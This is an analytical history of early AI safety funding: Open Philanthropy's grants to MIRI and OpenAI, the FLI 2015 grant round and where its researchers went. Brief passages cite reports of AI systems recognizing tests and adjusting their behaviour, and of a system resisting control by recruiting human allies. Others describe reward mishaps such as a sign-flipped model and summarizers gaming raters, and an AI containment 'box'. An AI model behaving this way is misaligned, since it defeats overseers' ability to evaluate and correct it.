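Open Philanthropy's old reservations about MIRI's communication therefore matter more now than its doubts about the mathematics. In 2016 an undiplomatic message might have put off the few hundred researchers who could have joined the field, but MIRI's main audience today is the public and politicians. There is little evidence of how well it reaches them. MIRI reports that members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but rcc (2026) objects in an online post, *rcc's Shortform*, that the campaign's video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would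 be dangerous.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million in its first fundraiser in six years, a little over half its target. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, gave MIRI another $10 million, 20 times the 2016 grant. MIRI does not give his reasons, and by then it had largely given up the research that Open Philanthropy reviewed, so the donation is weak evidence of whether he now thinks the reviewers were wrong.

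### How the 2016 judgment looks from 2026

The advisers' main point about relevance has held up well. They had thought agent foundations least likely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems all use deep learning. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if this took two decades. Developers do not use logical induction to design or check their systems.

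The judgment about progress was less reliable. The reviewers saw little value in two papers that soon led to MIRI's best-known result, partly because they read the papers separately, while MIRI was mainly interested in combining them. The project was unfinished, and only Dewey and Christiano knew how it would turn out. A second review a year later, with the finished paper, would have been a fairer test.

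One of Soares's two questions was whether basic research would change which kind of AI came first, and so far it has not. He also claimed that people cannot make smarter-than-human AI safe without understanding how it reasons, which remains unresolved. MIRI still believes this and now argues that governments should stop companies from building such systems until that understanding exists. It has given up most of its technical research but has not accepted the advisers' more hopeful view of machine learning.

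Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI still looks reasonable. It was less than a tenth the size of the first grant to CHAI, and it kept an unusual line of research going while its merits were unclear. The much larger renewal is harder to defend. The new evidence concerned the quality of MIRI's mathematics, but the strongest objection had always been that the mathematics would not apply to the AI people were likely to build.

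## The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant before it renewed MIRI's funding in October 2017 went to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* records an award of $30 million in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work, most of which was research on making AI more capable. The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

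### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a broader partnership, which it expected to do more good than the money. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a laboratory that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Another company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident whether it fitted. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that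 only worked on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and expected a close relationship with a leading laboratory to be useful in more situations than any single line of research.

When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, and it described OpenAI's leaders as apparently "highly value-aligned with us".

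### How large the grant was

The grant was about four and a half times the total FLI recommended for its 37 projects in 2015, and 60 times Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. It was equal to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015.

That $1 billion was a promise. According to Fortune (2024), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million.

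Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore 3% of the pledge, but about 22% of the money OpenAI received, if the $90 million includes it. It was at least two-thirds as much as Musk gave.

Even so, the grant was small compared with OpenAI's plans. OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. That summer its founders agreed to create a for-profit company, but the others soon fell out with Musk over who would control it. OpenAI has since said that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, preferred a for-profit company but would have stayed with the non-profit if it could have raised enough money. A grant of $10 million a year could help support a research laboratory, but it was too small to remove the need for a for-profit company.

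### Advisers who worked for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had earlier reviewed proposals for FLI, and Christiano had won one of its grants.

These ties were more serious than the friendships around the 2015 round. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. Amodei and Christiano were two of the four advisers it had used to review MIRI in 2016, and both now worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organizations. It did not say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano stepped aside from any part of the decision. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the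 grant before it was published.

The ties were also useful. Open Philanthropy probably knew more about OpenAI than an outside funder could have learned in months of interviews, and it expected the relationships to make communication easier. But friends inside an organization are unlikely to give a funder reasons not to support it. It would have been worth spending a small fraction of $30 million on an assessment by someone with no connection to OpenAI.

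### The case for safety work inside a leading laboratory

The best argument for the grant was that some safety research needs the most capable systems. A university group could study how to learn a person's preferences from their path through a grid, but in 2017 few universities could train the largest neural networks. Researchers inside a laboratory can also get their methods into its products more easily than outsiders, who have to persuade the laboratory to adopt them.

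A director can influence decisions that a research paper would not, such as whether to release a system or how to raise money. Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI then listed four directors: Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman. Karnofsky was the only one who wasn't a founder.

Karnofsky still makes a similar argument about AI companies. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a leading company can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, and can give the world evidence about what its systems do. But he also said that adding safety staff may help less than expected, because companies generally want someone working on safety and move other employees into those jobs when their safety researchers leave. If ten safety researchers join a company that would otherwise have moved six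 of its own people into safety, the company has only four more people working on safety than it would have had, and the six employees are free to make AI more capable.

### Did the money speed up AI?

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) presents the main objection as a dilemma. If $30 million was a lot of money to OpenAI, the grant would substantially expand an organization that Hoffman thought was increasing the risk from AI. If it was too little to matter, OpenAI must have wanted something else from the deal, most likely the approval of a respected safety funder.

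Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, wrote in online comments that OpenAI was effectively certain to have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner, though its other donors might have given more instead.

A laboratory that has $60 million and spends $40 million a year needs new money after 18 months, and a $30 million grant postpones that by nine months. During those months it does not need to please investors, which is why Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed AI down. But the laboratory also keeps its researchers at work, and may have better results to show investors at the end. The effect on the pace of progress therefore depends on how easily it could have found the money elsewhere. OpenAI probably could have, since it had famous founders and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Moskovitz's conclusion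 that the grant did not speed up AI is plausible, but no good evidence shows that it slowed AI down, as he hoped.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set useful precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so even people who thought OpenAI was harmful could think the grant was worthwhile.

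He went further in 2025, telling 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his worries had stayed away from AI companies ten years earlier, progress would have slowed only moderately. He also thought that delay would have been worth less than one today, because people were not doing much with the time they had then.

That last point is doubtful. A one-year delay in 2017, if it lasted, would have postponed later AI progress by a year, and researchers would have that extra year now, when they have capable systems to study and many more colleagues. The delay would have been worth little only if other laboratories had soon made up the lost progress.

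### Did the grant lend OpenAI credibility?

The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Hoffman feared that AI safety donors would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of grantees and take that as an endorsement. Since Open Philanthropy also funded most of the other safety groups, and those groups had not publicly criticized OpenAI, the whole field would seem to agree.

People who replied to Hoffman doubted that OpenAI needed the help, since it already had famous founders and could hire the people it wanted. One had never heard anyone cite the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Another pointed out that OpenAI had pledges of $1 billion, not necessarily the cash, and might simply have wanted the money. Later figures support that commenter. Hoffman replied that he was worried about people who would arrive a year later and not know the history.

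Moskovitz disputed that OpenAI had sold a board seat. He recalled Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?" and said it was normal for a young organization to offer seats to major backers. His account suggests Altman was not desperate for money, but it does not rebut Hoffman's view that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's name more than its money.

Open Philanthropy had hoped that the partnership would make safety work more respectable and give leading researchers better careers in it. It is difficult to do that at one laboratory without also making the laboratory more attractive to people who care about safety, so Hoffman was probably right that the grant had this effect. Whether that was a drawback depends on what those people achieved at OpenAI.

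### The safety research of 2017 to 2020

OpenAI published several well-known pieces of safety research while the grant was running. In Christiano and Amodei's June 2017 paper on training from human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They tested the idea with a judge that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two programs took turns revealing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The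 judge was also a program, so the test does not show that people would be as hard to mislead.

A 2019 project used human comparisons to train language models. The models trained to summarize mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, apparently because raters relied on quick checks and copied sentences are rarely false. In another experiment, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

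The board also oversaw work on governance. In its 2018 charter OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of concerns about misuse.

The grant deserves limited credit for the research. The paper on human comparisons appeared three months after the award, so most of the work must have come earlier. Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI, which had been interested enough in safety to seek funding for it. The grant was also unrestricted, so if a tenth of OpenAI's budget went to safety, only about $3 million of the grant did.

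Karnofsky may have had more effect as a director, for example by persuading OpenAI to give safety researchers more staff or computers. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but he was unsure what he could legally share and noted that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, but its grant page doesn't include the results of either.

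People also disagree about whether the most successful of this research made AI safer. Training from human feedback helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, which set off a much faster commercial race. Karnofsky acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that some people regard such methods as commercial improvements rather than safety measures, but they can be both. Funding safety research inside a company is most likely to speed up AI when the research also makes the product more useful, which is also when the company has the most reason to pay for the research itself.

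### The end of the board seat

At the end of 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, including Chris Olah, another of Open Philanthropy's former advisers. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has since said they wanted to pursue their own vision of how to build AI safely instead of arguing with someone else's. Christiano left at about the same time to start a non-profit research center.

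Karnofsky had by then married Daniela Amodei, which gave him a conflict of interest between OpenAI and a new competitor. He left the board in 2021 and endorsed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as his replacement. The partnership ended partly because of the same relationships that had helped bring it about, and several of the people Open Philanthropy had most trusted at OpenAI had left. Some effective altruists later complained that Open Philanthropy should have fought harder to keep the seat, though Karnofsky had stayed about a year longer than the three years the grant paid for.

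Toner's experience showed how limited a board's formal power could be. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all OpenAI employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

### From non-profit to company

In 2019, during the grant and while Karnofsky was on its board, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors but limited their profits and remained under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a conversion that removed the limit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake in the company and the right to appoint its directors. By December 2026 the foundation held $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

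Open Philanthropy has no share in this fortune because its $30 million was a donation. Musk, another donor, sued, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the conversion violated it (The Next Web). At the trial in May 2026, a former safety employee and a director who had voted to fire Altman suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

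Karnofsky has become less confident in unusual corporate structures. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to be "really into" them because he saw little else that he could be confident would help. He still thinks they are worth trying but now sees them as a large risk, because they can fail in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. He had joined Anthropic early in 2025, and because his wife's stake in it was worth a lot of money, he told listeners not to simply trust his judgment.

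Others connected with Open Philanthropy have also moved to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was leaving after almost seven years of research there to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 as a member of the non-profit's board and of its Safety and Security Committee.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". This is close to Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017, though Christiano joined the board without a $30 million grant and with far more evidence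 of the danger. He also asks the world to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can't judge Karnofsky's four years on the board that way, because most of what he did there is still confidential.

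## What the 2015 round achieved by its funders' own account, and where its researchers went

Both funders of FLI's 2015 round published accounts of its results. FLI counted papers and workshops at the end of 2016, and Open Philanthropy reviewed the round in April 2017. The longer projects still had more than a year to run, so neither account covers their final results.

### 43 papers and 87 workshops

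About 18 months after naming the grant recipients, the Future of Life Institute reported that the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or attended 87 workshops. The grants paid for only 15 workshops, along with five academic courses.

"Peer-reviewed" overstates how much review some of the papers received. FLI's list includes five preprints and reports from MIRI and FHI, and seven workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review than papers at a main conference. Only 18 of the 37 grants have a title on the list. Fallenstein's grant has six, and Ermon's and Rossi's have four each. Of the 19 grants with none, four paid for meetings and training and had little reason to produce papers, but the other 15 were for research.

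The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* gives 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops for that year, but the 2017 list has 43 titles, some of them magazine articles or papers still under review. Adding the two years' totals would also count some papers twice, because both lists include the paper on the cooperative game and one by Vincent Conitzer's team on moral decisions. A fair estimate is a little over 70 papers by the end of 2017. By then the list also included work by Alex Aiken, Fuxin Li and Long Ouyang, which left 12 research grants with no listed title. Some of those teams had results that FLI did not list, such as Ramana Kumar's work on the Botworld robot, which he had already presented.

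In December 2017 FLI opened a second competition, this time for research on AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. It said it made the change because near-term safety research was "now more firmly established". The number of papers partly supports this, but many of the authors were established researchers who would have published on some subject anyway.

### About $110,000 a paper

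The Future of Life Institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on the AI grants, and $2.6 million in 2016, 84% of it on AI research. That comes to about $4.8 million for 43 papers, or roughly $110,000 per paper. That amount would support a graduate student for nearly two years, by Open Philanthropy's cost estimate.

The cost per paper depends heavily on when the papers are counted, because FLI pays for a year's work in advance and papers often appear a year or more after the work begins. In 2017 FLI spent another $1.2 million on research, bringing the total to about $6 million, but the cost per paper fell to roughly $80,000 because papers from the earlier payments were still coming out.

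The figure also includes the 29% of the round that went to Bostrom's center and the four grants for meetings and training, which were not meant to produce papers. Leaving them out lowers the 2016 figure by about a quarter, if FLI paid all the grants at the same pace. Counting money from other funders would raise the figure. The paper on the cooperative game lists five of them, and if FLI paid for only half of the average paper, its full cost was about $220,000.

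Even an accurate cost per paper would be a poor guide to which grants were worth making. Fallenstein's $250,000 grant has six listed papers, at a low cost of about $42,000 each, but the outside reviewers of MIRI's work were unimpressed by two of them. Neither list includes a paper for Christiano's $50,000 grant.

### How Open Philanthropy sorted the grants

Open Philanthropy joined the round mainly to build the field, so in its review it asked which projects were likely to help the field grow and which would have happened anyway.

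| Grants | Open Philanthropy's view | Chance of happening without FLI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 projects | Particularly likely to help the field grow | Not given |
| 9 other projects | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| 6 policy and strategy projects | Probably not ones it would have funded | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| 8 grants to effective altruists | Perhaps a minor benefit from association with the other projects | Somewhat likely for similar projects |
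| 2 grants to CFAR and SPARC | Likely to be valuable | Not given |

These groups add up to 29 grants, which leaves eight without a comment. If the groups overlap, more than eight have no comment. They may overlap, because CFAR and SPARC both had close ties to effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy singled out 13 of the 37 projects, technical and otherwise, as good for the field or worth its own money. That is a modest endorsement, given that it had been "very pleased" with the panel's choices two years earlier. The two opinions are compatible, because the panel could have chosen well even if few applications were outstanding. FLI also wanted work on law, economics and policy, which Open Philanthropy was less interested in funding.

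Daniel Dewey, who judged which four projects would help the field most, had helped run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Either might have made the review too favorable, though it does not read that way. More seriously, Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and said it had low confidence in its judgments. It also left most of the projects unnamed to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot compare its opinions with what the projects later produced.

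### The projects that Open Philanthropy's money added

Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight or so winning projects that were below the cut-off until it contributed. It read their first-year reports and concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

Six out of eight is encouraging for projects near the bottom of the panel's ranking. But the grantees wrote the reports themselves, and eight projects is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of similar projects, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Open Philanthropy gave no comparable figure for the other 29 winners. If they did equally well, the panel's ranking was a poor predictor of success and a larger budget would have been well spent. If nearly all of them succeeded, the cut-off was in about the right place.

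Howie Lempel thought the benefits of taking part justified the $1,186,000. He was less confident that they justified the substantial time he spent, which he could have given to other causes.

### Effects on other funders

The most concrete effect the review found beyond the 37 projects was at the NSF. An NSF program director contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued that one of the NSF's calls for proposals should include language similar to FLI's. As a result, the NSF called for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Russell had earlier doubted that the NSF would fund long-term safety. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have somewhat more influence on funding agencies than it had expected.

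The grants may have had little to do with this. Open Philanthropy could connect the NSF's approach to the open letter, which came before the grant competition and cost far less, but was unsure whether the competition had played any part. It also suspected a link between the publicity around the round and a DARPA program on AI that can explain its decisions, though it had no specific evidence. It thought press coverage of AI risk had become somewhat more accurate, but did not know how much of the change was due to FLI. Since the round would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, it thought its own share of any such benefits was probably small.

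### Where the 37 investigators went

If the round was meant to build a field, its researchers' later careers are better evidence of whether it succeeded than their early papers. The table sorts the 37 principal investigators by their most recent known work on AI safety or a related subject.

| Latest known work | Investigators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety in 2025 or 2026 | Christiano, Evans, Russell | 3 |
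| A related role | Ouyang (research at OpenAI), Selman (affiliated with CHAI) | 2 |
| AI safety or strategy after 2017, not classified for 2026 | Bostrom (to 2024), Dietterich and Steinhardt (2022), Liang (2021), Ramana Kumar (2019) | 5 |
| On FLI's 2017 publication list, not classified after that | Aiken, Asaro, Conitzer, Ermon, Li, Parkes, Platzer, Rossi, Steunebrink, Wellman, Ziebart | 11 |
| Not classified after the first results | Baum, Cotton-Barratt, Fallenstein, Grace, Herd, Roff, Rubinstein, Salamon, Sotala, Vardi, Veloso, Wallach, Webb, Weld, Weller, Wooldridge | 16 |

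At least eight of the 37 (22%) therefore worked on AI safety or strategy after 2017. The true number is higher, because being in one of the last two rows doesn't mean that someone left. Katja Grace, for example, is in the last row, although AI Impacts continued after its grant ended. The table has no row for people who left the field because confirming that would require knowing everything they work on, whereas a single paper can show that someone is still in it.

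### Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang

Christiano has had the most prominent career in safety of the investigators who were students in 2015. After leading alignment research at OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI act in people's interests. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, before he joined OpenAI's board.

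In 2015 he planned to study systems that predict what their operator would decide, but his concerns have changed with the technology. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports on his Toronto lectures that November. He warned that AI systems can now recognize when people are testing them and adjust their behavior, and that a system resisting control could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another.

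Ouyang is less well known, but his later work reached far more people than most of the research FLI funded. His $99,750 grant was for program synthesis, in which a person gives a few examples and the computer writes a program that fits them. The difficulty, as Revathi Kumar (2016) describes it in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, is that a computer asked for a word starting with "a" may return just "a", which fits the request but is no help.

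Ouyang wanted computers to take into account why a person had chosen particular examples. In one of his tests, people saw A, AAA and AAAAA and had to guess the rule. "Any number of As" fits, but most people would guess "an odd number of As". To see why that is reasonable, suppose the strings can have one to six As, and someone picks three different ones at random from those that fit the rule. The first rule allows 20 possible sets of three and the second allows only one, so the examples are 20 times as likely under the second rule. A computer that started with the two rules equally probable should now give the second a probability of 95%. A program that checked only whether each rule fit the examples could not choose between them. Russell's group was studying a similar idea in the cooperative game.

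The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that learned to follow instructions and led to ChatGPT, also has a Long Ouyang as its first author. He is almost certainly the same person. *Pedagogical learning* (2017), which Ouyang wrote with Michael Frank, acknowledges the FLI grant, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists both papers in one author record, *Long Ouyang*. Bibliographies sometimes merge people who share a name, but the papers' subjects are also consistent with a single author. SourcePulse's copy of his GitHub profile, *Long Ouyang*, still described him as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2025.

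Christiano also co-wrote *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. Ryan Lowe, interviewed alongside Ouyang in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, says that Christiano wrote the document that first proposed the project. GPT-3 had learned to predict what someone on the internet might write next, so it did not reliably do what users asked. OpenAI hired people to write good answers for the model to imitate, then trained it further using human feedback.

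InstructGPT addressed the same gap between what people say and what they mean as Ouyang's FLI project, using a different method and much larger models. FLI's grant did not fund InstructGPT, but two people who had led separate FLI projects worked on it. Since it is one of the most influential papers in the field, this suggests that the panel was good at finding researchers who would later do important work.

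### Students, professors and their co-authors

At least three of the investigators, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ramana Kumar, were doctoral students in 2015, and all three continued to work in safety. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and supervised his own students. In *Verification / Security / Containment* (2019), a talk at an FLI workshop, Kumar discussed running an experimental AI inside a secure "box" with restricted inputs and outputs. He described this as useful for experiments and as a fallback, but not as a complete solution to controlling AI.

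The three grants totaled $174,800, less than 3% of the round, and half of that money paid for Steinhardt's summer program rather than his own research. Three people are too few to prove that students are the best investment, and all three were interested in safety before FLI paid them. Still, a small grant can matter more to a student who is choosing a subject than to a professor with several other funders.

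Owain Evans, who was further along in his career, also stayed in safety. Percy Liang is harder to classify because he runs a large laboratory that works on many subjects. In its 2017 list, FLI credited his grant with a way of tracing a model's prediction to the training examples that influenced it, and defenses against people who deliberately corrupt training data. Open Philanthropy later gave him two grants for safety research. But his students have gone in several directions. Sang Michael Xie, who did his doctorate under Liang, works at OpenAI on new capabilities and on using AI to improve AI. Xie may never have received FLI money, but an investigator's own career can be a poor guide to what the rest of the laboratory does.

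Counting only principal investigators also leaves out the people who did much of the research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on the cooperative game, became a professor at MIT. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Evans's co-author, founded Ought, according to CoCoLab, the Stanford research group where he and Ouyang had both worked. In the Arize interview, Ouyang mentions Ought as a group that breaks large tasks into small steps that people can check more easily. Jan Leike co-authored papers under both Fallenstein's and Evans's grants, and he too co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

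### Did the grants keep people in the field?

These careers do not show what would have happened without the grants. Russell, Bostrom, Evans and Christiano were all working on AI safety before July 2015 and would probably have continued. The grants are more likely to have changed the careers of people new to the subject, many of whom are in the table's unclassified rows.

The best available comparison would be between the 37 winners and the roughly 38 finalists who did not get a grant. If, for example, 12 of the winners and 10 of the other finalists worked on safety ten years later, the shares would be 32% and 26%, a difference of about two careers. Even those two might not be due to the money, because the panel was trying to pick the researchers with the most to contribute. A fairer version would compare only the projects just above and just below the cut-off, where the panel saw the least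 difference in quality. FLI and Open Philanthropy had the rankings to do this, but neither has published such a comparison.

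## Whether the research field lasted, and how much the early money explains

Signs that a research field has lasted include a growing number of researchers, money from more than one source, regular places to meet and publish, ways to train newcomers, and results that others build on. Technical AI safety shows most of these signs. They are better evidence than the careers of 37 investigators, because a field can outlast the people who started it. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the money given from 2015 to 2017, because AI was advancing quickly at the same time and much larger donations followed.

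### Spending and staff from 2014 to 2017

AI Impacts estimated how much organizations spent on AI safety in each of the early years.

| Year | Spending | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

These figures include strategy, ethics and outreach as well as technical research. They count money in the year the work took place, not the year a donor announced the grant. For FLI's projects, AI Impacts assumed no spending in 2015, 37% of the total in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The projects account for about $2.3 million of the 2016 figure and about two-thirds of that year's increase. Most of the remaining increase came from companies, whose spending rose from about $700,000 to $1.6 million.

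The company figures are especially rough. AI Impacts estimated researchers' time from conversations and assumed each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. When a researcher left a modestly paid non-profit job for OpenAI, the recorded cost could rise about tenfold even if the research stayed the same. Several key people moved to OpenAI or DeepMind in 2016. The forecast for 2017 relied on guesses about how fast new centers would hire, and it left out Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal.

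Even at the end of 2016, few people worked on technical safety full time. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each. More than 50 organizations had some kind of safety program, so most must have been very small.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has the equivalent of roughly 600 full-time people in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author's count for 2022 was 300 in technical work and 100 in other work. The estimates are intuitive guesses based on each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Readers pointed out dozens of missing organizations and thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, so the true total is probably higher.

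The author's figures for earlier years are much less reliable, because the author assumed that every organization had always had its present number of staff. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. For 2015 the method gives a total of about 50, while one person who was there remembered 30 at most.

Funding has grown even faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI.

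Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for applicants and donors, gives a wider estimate. The 13 funders in its main table gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, and the totals double-count some money that passes between funders. The totals also measure something different from the early series, because they count multi-year grants in full when funders promise them and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

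Subject to those cautions, funding rose more than a hundredfold between 2015 and 2025, while the number of people in the field rose less than fortyfold, from perhaps 30 to about 1,100. Rising costs explain part of the difference. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organizations it supports to buy more computing power and to pay enough to compete for the best researchers.

The field still depends heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total on Manifund's list, and its expected share for 2026 is about 54%. The funding is also less independent than the number of separate funds suggests. For example, Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn had started funding in 2019. The largest newcomer on the list is the OpenAI Foundation,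 which owns a large stake in an AI company and had not published its safety grants by November 2026.

Other donors now give enough to matter. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient Giving among the main supporters of one research group. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled that year to over $200 million, though this covers all its causes. The field has also survived the closure of small funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, closed in August 2026, and its managers sent most of the remaining money to existing applicants.

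Newcomers have more ways to enter the field than they had in 2015. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to Manifund. It offers up to $200,000 to people changing careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide, whereas FLI's applicants in 2015 waited four months after the first deadline. These figures don't measure how many recipients found safety jobs and kept them.

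There is less evidence about meetings and publications, though FLI's workshop series and CHAI's yearly workshops let researchers meet regularly. Others have clearly built on some of the results, above all training from human feedback.

### FLI's second competition and the rest of Musk's donation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second grant competition, which was smaller than its first. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) told applicants that many new groups and funders had entered the field since 2015, but that most worked on short-term problems. Proposals therefore had to concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks, or explain why the work was a necessary step toward making AGI safe. FLI expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and related technical fields, up from 50%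 in 2015.

The Future of Life Institute received applications from 181 teams, which asked for $47 million in total, and awarded $2 million of Musk's money to ten of them. About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015. Fewer applied than in 2015, but that could be because the subject was narrower, not because interest in safety had fallen.

The grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 to study how to control an idealized, universal form of AI. Allan Dafoe received the same amount for his governance program. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 for research on safe learning and on verifying systems that involve both people and AI. The Anh Han at Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make developers in an AI race keep a safety agreement. Only Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon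 had also led projects in the first round, so eight of the ten leaders were new, which is a modest sign that the pool of researchers had widened.

FLI had kept about $4 million of Musk's original donation for later. It described the second round as a continuation of the program it had announced in January 2015, so the round's $2 million probably came from this reserve. The two competitions would then not account for about $2 million of the donation. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical research proposals, which was probably the second round.

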